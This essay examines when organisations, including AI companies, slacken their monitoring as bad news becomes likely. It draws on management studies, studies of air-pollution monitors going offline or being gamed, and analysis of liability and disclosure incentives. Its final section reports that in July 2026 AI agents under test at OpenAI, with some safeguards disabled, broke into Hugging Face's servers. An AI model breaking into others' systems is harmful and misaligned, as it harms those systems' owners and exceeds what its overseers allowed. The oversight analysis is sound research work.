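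Anand and colleagues suggest that senior managers examine individual figures closely only when the organisation is doing badly overall. Otherwise they leave their subordinates alone, and a poor result in one area gets little extra attention. If this is right, it is worrying for AI companies, because a developer with fast-growing sales and a worsening incident record would look more like the five hospitals where nothing happened.

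The study is too small to settle much. The researchers analysed each hospital separately, and finding clear results in two hospitals and unclear results in five does not prove that the two groups differ. Their statistical model also does not include a general trend over time. If managers were gradually getting used to the system while revenue was falling, the two would appear connected even if neither affected the other.

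A manager who runs 50 extra reports after a failure may be looking for the fault or for an excuse. Anand and colleagues expected managers to search after failures partly because people like to find outside causes for them. They cite a study of eight mergers between Finnish and Swedish companies, in which managers credited successes to their own actions and blamed failures on cultural differences.

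A much larger field experiment, reported in *Information, Incentives, and Attention* by Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, shows how useful information can be to managers who have lacked it. The researchers randomly divided 362 supermarket managers at a German retail chain into four groups. The chain had mainly judged stores on sales, and managers didn't know how much profit each product made. One group got access to the profit figures and online training about profit, a second got bonuses based on profit, a third got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

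The information raised monthly profit by about €1,170 per store and the bonus by about €1,007. Together they raised it by €1,440, much less than the sum of the two. Manthei and colleagues think this is because managers could also learn from either measure alone that profit mattered. Managers did use the figures, for example by giving high-margin products better places in the store. When used separately, the information and the bonus each had the largest effect in the first month, which fits the idea that attention fades.

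The experiment did not measure avoidance, and these managers had little reason to avoid the figures. The figures were new, nobody had blamed the managers for the old ones, and they could act on what they learned by moving products around. But the fading effect suggests that attention to a new dashboard at an AI company may drop within weeks simply because it is no longer new, so a decline in viewing doesn't prove that anyone is afraid of what it shows.

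*Self-serving Incentives of Managers* (Arshad, 2019) came closer to measuring avoidance, in a laboratory experiment that later became part of a doctoral thesis, *Performance management systems in modern organizations* (2020). Managers had to evaluate employees, and some earned less if they rated an employee highly. These managers collected less information about how the employees had done, and even those who collected all of it interpreted it in a more self-interested way. The avoidance weakened when employees proposed their own evaluations and managers saw these afterwards.

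Arshad's managers avoided news that an employee had done well, which was bad for them only because it would have obliged them to pay more. Their behaviour is therefore closer to strategic non-monitoring than to the ostrich effect. A manager could treat a complaint the same way if it would oblige her to withdraw a profitable product.

The best-known evidence suggests that company boards pay more attention when their firm is in trouble. In *Board meeting frequency and firm performance*, Vafeas (1999) examined 307 firms from 1990 to 1994 and found that boards met more often after the share price fell. Operating performance improved after years of unusually frequent meetings, especially at firms that had been doing badly. This doesn't show that the meetings helped, since firms often recover somewhat after an exceptionally bad year whatever their directors do.

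A meeting also doesn't show that directors looked at anything they would rather not see. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* treats the number of meetings as a good guide to changes in one board's activity over time, but a poorer one for comparing boards of different sizes. Outsiders seldom know what directors discuss, and *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* (2022) describes the meetings as "still a dark room" for researchers. Directors might spend an extra meeting on the cause of the decline, or on how to explain it to shareholders.

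### Why the investor studies are stronger

The investor studies separate having a reason to expect bad news from checking for it, but none of the studies of managers does. Hospital managers and their superiors already knew that income was falling, and every director could see the share price, so the researchers measured how people responded to a problem that was already obvious. These boards are more like the investors who logged in again during the 2008 crash than those who stayed away after an ordinary fall.

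The main Vanguard study also followed 100,000 individual accounts, while the hospital study had only seven monthly totals, each of which could combine one manager who ran hundreds of reports with several who ran none. Nobody appears to have recorded whether managers take longer to open a report when they have reason to expect it to be bad. The laboratory experiments did track individual choices, but those choices involved screams or small payments.

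There is indirect evidence that managers avoid unwelcome information in ordinary work. A review by Golman and colleagues cites several studies in which managers avoided arguments against decisions they had provisionally made. A product manager who approved a release and then ignored early complaints about it would be doing something similar. But an argument from a colleague is easier to dismiss than a count of harmed customers, and people may avoid arguments because they dislike conflict.

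### What seems to decide the direction

Four conditions could explain why managers and boards sometimes monitor more closely and sometimes look away. No study has varied all four together, so their relative importance is unknown.

Of the reasons for looking away, personal blame has the clearest experimental support. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eil and Rao in which volunteers took an IQ test or had others rate their looks, and then got a partial result. Those who were disappointed by it were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it. Bénabou notes that this avoidance disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random. People apparently didn't mind seeing a low rank that didn't reflect on them. This suggests that a company should not rely on the people who approved an AI system to decide how closely to examine its failures. But once a failure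 is public, blame may make people search more, because a manager who investigates energetically appears to be in control.

A clear target makes poor performance harder to explain away. Income and share prices are single numbers, and everyone agrees that a fall is bad. Companies with many goals have more room to interpret their results. Tuck School of Business' *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure* quotes Audia as warning that "having too many goals can make corporations less accountable". Incident data is especially open to favorable interpretation because it covers everything from service failures to deliberate misuse, so a manager can usually find one category that improved.

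People who can fix a problem have more to gain from knowing about it. In the product launch example, a fifth of a member's outcome depended on her own choice. When her colleagues were in denial, she lost 10 by facing the facts and 9.5 by joining the denial. If half of her outcome depended on her own choice, she would lose only 6.25 by facing the facts and still lose 9.5 by denying them. She would then accept the evidence whatever her colleagues did. An engineer who can switch off a faulty feature therefore has more reason to face evidence of a problem than a support worker who can only pass complaints to another department.

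Finally, whether managers and directors look at bad news partly depends on whether other people can see it too. Directors can't pretend not to know the share price, and the managers in Arshad's experiment collected more information when employees had put forward their own assessments. An AI company's incident data is usually visible only to its own staff, so a manager who doesn't look has little reason to fear that someone else will. Giving outsiders access would remove that protection, but it could also give companies a strategic reason not to monitor.

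## Do regulated bodies stop measuring when a bad reading is expected?

In the United States, state and local governments run the monitors for outdoor air pollution and face the consequences of bad readings. Many also publish air quality forecasts, and a federal database shows the days on which each monitor produced no data. Researchers can therefore check whether monitors stop on days when their operators expect bad air. This is a more direct way to measure state-dependent monitoring than any study of managers or boards has used.

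### Why a missing day can be useful

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution under the Clean Air Act and uses readings from state and local agencies to decide whether each county meets them. A county that exceeds the limits is in "nonattainment", which is expensive. The state has to write a detailed plan to clean up the air, existing factories may need new equipment, and new ones must use the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs. If the state fails to act, the federal government can block money for roads.

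The EPA generally expects a monitor to deliver at least 75% of its scheduled readings each quarter. It leaves missing days out of the average, which in effect assumes they were like the rest. For years the main limit for fine particles (PM2.5) was an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose the true level is 12 on 80 days of a quarter and 40 on the other ten. A complete record averages 15.1, just over the limit. If the monitor is off on the ten bad days, the average is 12, and the monitor has still delivered 89% of its readings.

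An agency that wanted to cheat would need to know which days to skip, because skipping days at random wouldn't help. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution.

### The alert-day test

Suspicion first fell on a PM2.5 monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey, which recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September 2013, its longest gap in about a decade. During this gap, on 9 September, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from nearby Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge as an act of political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. An EPA investigation blamed an equipment malfunction for the missing data. The economist Eric Zou told Resources, a publication of the research institute Resources for the Future, that of the several devices on the roof, only the particle monitor seemed to have failed. But the monitor stopped three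 days before the lanes closed, so a cover-up would have required its operators to know about the closure in advance.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, left that incident aside and asked whether the same monitor tended to stop whenever its operators expected pollution. They could not observe expectations directly, so they used public air-quality alerts. Local agencies issue these, often a day ahead, when they forecast unhealthy levels of pollution. Each alert is therefore a dated record of what the local government expected.

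Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. For each one, the researchers noted whether the monitor had produced data on the first day of the alert and on each of the 30 days before and after it. They then compared the seven days centred on the alert with those 11 to 30 days before or after it.

The monitor delivered 88% of its readings on days further from an alert. The figure was 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert, and almost 29 points lower on the alert day and the day before, a fall of about a third. Across the 21 episodes, the monitor missed eight or nine readings on each of these two days, compared with the usual two or three.

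To see how often chance would produce such a result, Mu and colleagues repeated the comparison 5,000 times, each time with 21 randomly chosen dates. In 1.4% of these sets, the difference was at least as large in either direction. This is fairly strong evidence, but weaker than it would be for a monitor chosen at random, because people already suspected this one.

The number of readings also began to fall before the alert day. Pollution usually builds up over several days, and forecasters can predict it. If issuing an alert disrupted the monitor, the fall should have started on the alert day.

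If these gaps were deliberate, the local government was avoiding a record that the EPA would count. This differs from the ostrich effect, in which people avoid the bad news itself, because the government had just warned the public that the air would be bad. It would be a very pure case of strategic non-monitoring, and it would show that an organisation can know about a problem, and even announce it, without the problem appearing in its official data.

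### From one monitor to 1,359

Mu and colleagues ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to operate every day. The monitors measured six pollutants in 167 counties with alert programmes, from 2004 to 2015.

With this many monitors tested, chance alone would flag about 68 at the usual 5% threshold. The test flagged 159, or 11.7%. The researchers then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that sets a stricter threshold so that only about 5% of the flagged monitors should be false alarms. After the correction, about 70 monitors were still flagged, or 5.2% of all monitors.

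They also checked in another way whether chance was responsible. The test flags monitors that record either unusually many or unusually few of their scheduled readings around alerts, and chance should produce about as many of each. The excess of flagged monitors over what chance would produce came from those with unusually few readings.

The remaining monitors showed no change around alerts on average, so the typical agency does not seem to do this. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained most of the flagged monitors. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in Phoenix, but one of 29 in Chicago and two of 51 in Philadelphia. Since the test used no information about location, Mu and colleagues took the clusters as a sign of local government influence. They may be right, but monitors in one city share alert dates, weather and often staff, so a harmless local habit would also produce a cluster.

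The link with penalties is more informative. Monitors in counties with a history of nonattainment were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, and drops in readings accounted for the whole difference. The difference persisted when counties were compared within the same state. Unlike the other monitors, flagged PM2.5 monitors also produced fewer readings in their more polluted years. Both findings are what we would expect from agencies worried about penalties.

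Mu and colleagues estimated the missing readings by averaging those from other monitors within 20 miles, giving the closest the most weight. At the flagged PM2.5 monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have been above 15 micrograms, and 2.7% above the separate daily limit of 35. These estimates are incomplete because most missing readings had no working monitor close enough to fill them in.

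### Could the monitors simply have broken down?

Hot, still weather can cause smog and might also strain equipment, so monitors might fail on alert days without anyone intending it. Mu and colleagues think this is unlikely. Agencies keep gas monitors in temperature-controlled shelters, and particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms, while more than 99% of daily readings were below 100. The researchers also trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict missing days from temperature, rain, wind and other weather data, but none did better than always guessing that the monitor was working. So weather is not a major cause of missing data in general, though it could still explain the gaps at a few badly maintained sites.

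Quality control is another possible cause. When a monitor fails a regular check, the agency has to throw out all the readings since the monitor last passed, often two weeks' worth. That would leave long gaps rather than a short, sharp dip around an alert.

EPA officials who saw the results suggested, more charitably, that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. If so, the monitors missed the episode because of the maintenance.

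Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The people who repair monitors may also prepare forecasts and answer calls from the public, or work alongside those who do, so repairs might have to wait in a bad week. Mu and colleagues argue that problems with staff or equipment should affect monitors everywhere, not just a flagged minority. But some agencies are presumably more short-staffed than others, and their monitors would form clusters too. Overload could therefore produce gaps in monitoring that look very much like deliberate ones.

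For these reasons, the test is better for finding monitors to investigate than for proving intent. Mu and colleagues call the flagged monitors "interesting" and point out that the readings understate pollution whatever the reason for the gaps.

### Behaving better on measured days

A regulated body can also change the conditions being measured without interfering with the measurements. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found evidence of this in a system where nobody had to switch off a monitor.

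Many particle monitors collect dust on a filter, which a technician must fetch and a laboratory must weigh. To save money, the EPA let many sites take a reading only once every six days, and it published the dates a year at a time. The six-day cycle rotates through the days of the week, so the readings should be representative as long as nobody acts differently because of the schedule.

To see what happened on the other five days, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures haze from small particles. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Haze was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dipped on the monitored day.

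Weather and business don't run on a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain innocently. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar, and found no gap around sites that measured every day or around sites that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The 490 sites that closed during the period had a gap of about 2% while they operated and none afterwards. After they closed, pollution rose on what had been the measured days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on measured days rather than moving them to other days.

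Haze was more than 7% higher on unmonitored days when a county's PM2.5 in the previous month had been above the annual limit, but there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. A 7% gap all year would make the true average nearly 6% higher than the recorded one, enough to hide a violation in a county that recorded 14.5 micrograms per cubic meter.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory gains little by cutting pollution on its own. Local governments have more reason to act, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. But this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain much of the gap. The gap was larger in counties with a lot of wood-products manufacturing, which runs at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production by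 a day.

*Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) found that coal-fired power plants emitted more when the wind was blowing their pollution away from the nearest monitor. A one-standard-deviation shift in that direction raised sulphur dioxide emissions by 0.8% and nitrogen oxide emissions by 0.4%. The plants burned no more fuel on these days, so they had probably turned down their pollution controls. The effect was stronger in nonattainment counties, and Sun could not detect it where the nearest monitor was in another state. Choosing measurement dates at random would not prevent this, because the plants can tell from the wind when a monitor is likely to detect their pollution.

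Choosing when to measure and behaving better when measured both make the record look too good, but only the first is slackened monitoring. An AI deployer does the first if it switches off logging in a bad week. It does the second if it logs everything but puts extra staff on its chatbot during the week of an audit, so that the auditor sees an unusually good week. A surprise audit would help with the extra staffing, but it would do little about the missing logs unless the auditor also asked why there were none for the week before.

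### What the Inspector General found

Zou's study prompted the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, to investigate. Its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) compared days when PM2.5 monitoring sites were online with days when they were offline. It took pollution levels for both mainly from the daily estimates of a model that combines satellite data, weather and ground readings.

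From 2014 to 2020, estimated pollution was about 4% higher when sites that should run every day were offline, and about 9% higher when sites that run every third day were. The results for sites on the six-day schedule were inconclusive. The office also tested each site separately, with a strict correction for the number of tests:

| Type of site | Sites tested | Significantly more pollution when offline | Significantly less pollution when offline |
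|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 609 | 22 | 24 |
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 | 17 |

The intermittent sites are very lopsided, while the everyday sites are split about evenly. Everyday sites have no scheduled days off, so they are the natural place to look for agencies choosing when to measure, and the even split suggests that agencies don't generally do this. The Inspector General's office thinks wildfires may have distorted these results. Wildfires cause extreme pollution that the EPA excludes when it judges compliance, so agencies have no reason to hide it. With a less strict threshold, 71 everyday sites had more pollution when offline and 43 had less.

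The 9% figure should be treated with caution. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at sites on the three-day schedule, too small to distinguish from zero. The Inspector General compared averages without adjusting for weather, season or differences between sites. The office's pollution model also used readings from ground monitors, so its estimates might differ between online and offline days even if pollution was the same. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the office.

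The evaluation says its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". The office also found no misuse of the codes that agencies enter to explain missing readings, but the EPA checks very few of these codes. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The office estimates that the agency submits some 446,000 entries for PM2.5 alone over the three years an audit covers, and that nearly 3,000 of them are codes for missing values. An audit that small would be unlikely to catch an agency that misused a few dozen codes.

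The evaluation also describes a 2022 EPA screening that is closer to the alert-day test. It found that 79 of 1,343 PM2.5 sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days, but it found no such tendency across the network as a whole. Some of the flagged sites will be false alarms. Still, the result agrees with Mu and colleagues' finding that only a small minority of monitors look abnormal.

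The sites with more pollution when their monitors are offline are a small minority, but 31 of these 173 sites would go from meeting the current limit to exceeding it if the EPA took the gap into account.

The first of the office's two recommendations was to stop publishing the intermittent monitoring schedule and give it only to air agencies and their laboratories. The EPA did this in December 2024, while the evaluation was still under way. Factories will now find it harder to plan around the dates, but the agencies still have them, and local governments are among those that bear the consequences of nonattainment. Keeping the schedule secret also does nothing about monitors that are supposed to run every day but stop on high-pollution days.

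The second recommendation does address missing data, by asking the EPA to compare monitors regularly with other measurements, such as satellite data, and to follow up where a site appears to be missing pollution. The EPA promised a screening tool for PM2.5 by 30 January 2026. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, Paul Bergstrand, an assistant inspector general, could not say whether the EPA was using such tools.

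A tougher approach is to make missing data expensive. Mu and colleagues describe a rule in the Acid Rain Program, the EPA's trading scheme for power-plant emissions. If a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor captures less than 90% of hours, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A gap then costs the plant at least as much as almost any true reading, so the operator wants the monitor to work, especially on bad days. Nobody has to prove why a monitor was off. Compliance in the programme is close to perfect.

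### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies resemble the local agencies in some important ways. They mostly monitor their own systems and would face many of the consequences of a bad result. They also get early signs of trouble, such as a rise in complaints, which could serve the same purpose as a pollution forecast. And they have at least as much freedom to leave gaps in their monitoring, since few outsiders could notice one.

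Most of the differences between air monitoring and AI monitoring make slackening harder to detect at an AI company. The EPA knows how many readings each monitor should report, so it can see when one is missing. Nobody has set a comparable number for chatbot transcripts. Air agencies publish their alerts, while an AI company's expectations stay in internal messages, which makes the alert-day test hard to run from outside. Satellites provide a separate measure of air pollution, but outsiders have little to compare with an AI company's own logs of chatbot conversations. There are also few companies to compare, since only a handful develop leading AI models, whereas Mu and colleagues had more than a thousand monitors.

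It is less clear whether an AI company would be more tempted than a local agency to slacken its monitoring. A county that exceeds a numerical limit faces known and costly consequences. The consequences for AI companies are less definite, which weakens their motive to slacken, but they are also less likely to be caught. Fear of blame may give them a further reason to avoid measuring, because an AI developer measures the faults of its own product, while a local agency measures pollution that comes mostly from other people's cars and factories.

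In one respect, AI companies have less excuse for gaps in monitoring. Some air monitors need a technician to visit for every reading, and nobody can take a missed reading later. Software can log a chatbot's conversations automatically, and if the company keeps the logs, a reviewer who was too busy during a bad week can read them a month later.

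## When does an AI company gain from not knowing?

Gaps in air-quality records around pollution alerts were more common in counties with a history of breaching federal limits, where another bad reading could be expensive. An AI company could have a similar reason not to read its logs, even if nobody there minded hearing bad news. The company would gain from not knowing about a fault if having known about it would cost more than finding it would save.

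### What knowing can cost

Someone injured by an AI system in the United States can bring a negligence claim against the company responsible, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the company's own records of a risk can help prove that its product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. If the company knew about a serious danger and ignored it, it may have to pay punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation as a punishment.

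The company can also cite the same records as proof that it was careful. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, worry that developers will investigate and document risks less because the records might later be used as evidence against them.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant emails and reports from the other. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies will therefore tend not to document dangers unless the law requires it. They quote published legal advice in which an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw and the email later counts against the company in court. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 case that Ford lost after its internal communications about risk became evidence.

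Lawyers give this advice to companies in general, and nobody has checked whether engineers at AI companies follow it. An engineer who phones a supervisor instead of writing has still looked at the problem. But reviewing thousands of chatbot conversations takes a systematic process, which produces counts, flags and summaries. A company that wants nothing in writing will therefore find it hard to monitor its systems at all.

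A developer can also avoid records by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It can log what customers do with a model on its own servers, but anyone can run a copy of a published model without sending the developer any data. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. Publishing the weights also makes misuse more likely, so requiring that proof can benefit developers who make the riskier choice, although a court might decide that the choice was itself careless.

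A company can also be obliged to act once it knows about a problem. Some duties to report an incident begin only when the company learns of it, and a company that discovers a serious danger may have to withdraw a profitable product. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Three of them were at Google DeepMind when they did this work, so the warning comes partly from inside a leading developer, but it is a prediction and they give no example.

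Bad publicity may matter more than the law. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the threat a lawsuit posed to companies' reputations deterred them more than the money they stood to lose. A developer that publishes the faults it finds can also look worse than a rival that never searched for any.

### When looking pays

A simple model can weigh these costs against the gain from fixing a fault. The numbers below are invented.

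Suppose a deployer is deciding whether to review a month of chatbot conversations. Let p be the chance that the chatbot has a fault, which the review would reveal. Let B be what the company gains by finding and fixing the fault, L the extra cost of having known about it, and c the cost of the review. Compared with not looking, the value of looking is:

p(B − L) − c

Suppose the review costs $0.1 million and a repaired fault is worth $2 million to the company. The table shows the value of doing the review when having known about a fault costs the company a lot and when it costs little.

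| Chance of a fault | Value of looking if L is $3 million | Value of looking if L is $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.15 million | −$0.025 million |
| 20% | −$0.3 million | +$0.2 million |
| 40% | −$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |

When L is $3 million, each fault the company finds leaves it $1 million worse off, so looking becomes less attractive as a fault becomes more likely. When L is $0.5 million, each fault it finds leaves it $1.5 million better off, and looking is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 7%. Signs of a fault therefore discourage a company from looking only if having known costs it more than it gains from the repair. Otherwise they encourage it to look, as the theory of problemistic search predicts.

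In the middle column, however, the company wouldn't look even when a fault was unlikely, so its monitoring is poor but doesn't slacken as the risk rises. Monitoring can slacken only if the company has some reason to look when a fault is unlikely. For example, chatbot conversations also show what customers want, which might be worth $0.3 million a month. Looking would then be worth $0.15 million when the chance of a fault is 5%, and −$0.2 million when it is 40%. The company would read the conversations until the chance reached 20%, then stop.

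B includes harm to customers only as far as the company expects to pay for it through refunds, lawsuits and lost business. A company also can't lose more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether its model does one trillion dollars of damage or five. Beyond that point, the company gains nothing by preventing further damage.

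The model treats the company as a single decision-maker that cares only about money. For whoever has to read the conversations, L would also include the kind of dread that keeps some investors from checking their accounts. Fear of losing their job would add to L too, even where the company as a whole would be better off knowing.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied a version of this problem in which sellers can test their products for free. If sellers may hide bad results, buyers have reason to suspect any seller who stays silent, since that seller could have tested and reported a good result. If sellers must disclose whatever they find, buyers can attribute silence to a lack of testing rather than a bad result. A duty to disclose can therefore make it safer for sellers not to test.

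Tests cost money, and they cost some firms more than others. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that when this is so, firms test less if they have to publish the results.

Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or faulty. The developer will earn $10 million if customers know it is safe, $2 million if they know it is faulty, and $5 million if they know that nobody has tested it. If the developer must publish any result, testing brings in $6 million on average. That is $1 million more than not testing, so the developer will pay up to $1 million for a test.

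If publication is voluntary, the developer can announce a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Customers will be wary of silence, but some silent developers haven't tested, so a silent developer might still earn $4.5 million. Testing now brings in $7.25 million on average, which is $2.75 million more than not testing, so the developer will pay up to $2.75 million for a test. If the test costs $2 million, the developer will run it only if allowed to hide a bad result.

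Less testing does not always harm society. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concludes that sellers who may keep quiet have too strong an incentive to gather information, and that society does better by requiring them to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. When disclosure is voluntary, customers get more good news, but sellers hide the bad news, which customers need most when a product is dangerous.

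In these models, firms typically start out knowing no more about their products than buyers do, but a company with mounting complaints already knows more than its customers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* examines sellers in that position and finds that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best possible outcome. Under some conditions it is better to let them not disclose. Signs of trouble can therefore weaken the case for a duty to disclose just when customers would most want one.

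A government could avoid the problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as report the results, but it would have to know what to test for. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator would find it much harder to list everything that might go wrong with a system that can write software, give medical advice and talk to teenagers.

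### Penalties for faults a company finds itself

During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this to the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the disclosure. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't investigated.

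Pfaff and Sanchirico show why ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little. Suppose a factory causes $10 million of harm, which it could prevent for $6 million if it investigated first. Investigating leaves evidence, so the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting the harm if the factory has investigated and a 20% chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $20 million. A factory that has investigated then expects to pay $10 million, equal to the harm, so it would rather spend $6 million to prevent it. But a factory that doesn't investigate expects to pay only $4 million, which saves it $2 million plus the cost of the investigation and leaves the public to suffer $10 million of harm.

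If the repair would cost $12 million, the factory has even less reason to investigate. It wouldn't make the repair, so investigating would only raise its expected fine from $4 million to $10 million. A negligence rule, under which a factory would owe nothing for harm that cost too much to prevent, would remove this second problem but not the first.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's main solution is to fine companies more if they haven't investigated. If the fine for companies that hadn't investigated were $50 million, the factory would expect to pay $10 million if it stayed ignorant, and would investigate whenever doing so cost less than $4 million. Ramakrishnan similarly suggests that an AI developer that injures someone should owe extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Both proposals require somebody outside the company to judge how hard it looked. Ramakrishnan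 doubts that changing liability alone would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate.

American regulators mostly tried leniency instead. From 1995, the EPA waived the part of a fine that reflected a violation's seriousness if a company had found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within ten days and corrected it within sixty. By 2000, 21 states had also given companies some protection against having their audits used as evidence.

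The results suggest that leniency works within limits. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Keeping audits private and granting limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy were minor compared with those the agency's inspectors uncovered. Companies may have kept quiet about their worst problems, but the policy also excluded violations that might cause serious harm, so companies had little reason to report these under it.

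Several proposals for AI follow the same approach. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from what they report, and van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could make investigating a risk count as evidence of care. The second proposal looks safer given the pollution data, because a developer that investigated and then did nothing could still lose in court.

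### Why ignorance may not pay

Many people expect liability to discourage companies from staying ignorant of risks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes it as a direct financial incentive for companies to identify risks and test for them before release. This is true only if companies can't easily avoid liability by showing that they didn't know about a risk.

Not knowing about a danger often doesn't protect a company, because a court can ask what the company should have known. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug "with actual or constructive knowledge" that it is too harmful for anyone to use. Constructive knowledge covers what the company would have known if it had taken proper care. In several lawsuits over suicides, part of the plaintiffs' accusation is that OpenAI squeezed months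 of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI maintains that it tested thoroughly.

Courts treat a failure to follow common safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so how much a company should have known depends partly on what others in its industry do. This standard is less useful for AI, because companies have not yet agreed on how often someone should check the logs. An injured person must also show that proper monitoring would have prevented the injury, which is hard if the company kept no records. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a similar difficulty will protect developers that test too little. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless.

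Strict liability would make ignorance less useful. A strictly liable company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so it saves money by finding faults early. Pfaff and Sanchirico contrast their result with an earlier model by Shavell, in which strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate. In that model, investigating doesn't make a company any more likely to be caught.

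An AI company might still gain from not knowing about a danger under strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues listed strict liability as a possible remedy for some AI risks in 2024, but Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors, was more sceptical by 2026. Proof that a company knew about a danger could still bring punitive damages. Evidence that its product caused the harm would also cost the company more, because the injured person would no longer need to prove carelessness as well. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

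Insurers could make it expensive for companies not to know about problems in their AI systems, before anyone is hurt. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require regular tests of AI systems and use the scores to set prices. A company that refused to test might pay more or get no cover. At present, most of the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) falls under older policies that neither mention it nor include it in the price. Several of the group work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risks, and would benefit if the market for AI insurance grew.

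A company also gains little from ignorance if the fault will come to light anyway, as it often does when millions of people use a product. The earlier model can include this. Let s be the chance that a fault comes to light even if the company doesn't look, and N the extra penalty it would then pay for not having looked. The value of looking becomes:

p(B − L + sN) − c

The company in the earlier example loses $1 million on every fault it finds. If N is $4 million and the chance of a fault is 40%, looking is still worth −$0.34 million when the chance of exposure is 10%, but $0.46 million when it is 60%. When the chance of exposure is above 25%, signs of trouble make the company more willing to look.

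The chance of exposure varies a lot between faults. A bank's customers will notice if its chatbot gives them the wrong balance, and some will complain. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The developer's logs may be the only evidence, and in such cases the developer risks the least by not reading them.

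## What have AI companies done when warning signs appeared?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published an account of what its staff had seen and when, so this is the best-documented case of an AI developer responding to warning signs.

The agents were running in internal tests, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research prototype the company never intended to release. The case is therefore better evidence of how staff handle warnings than of how closely OpenAI monitors the products it sells.

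### Two months of warnings

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives "months before" the break-in, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, but "months before" leaves it unclear whether the employees sent them before the first signs of trouble from the agents.

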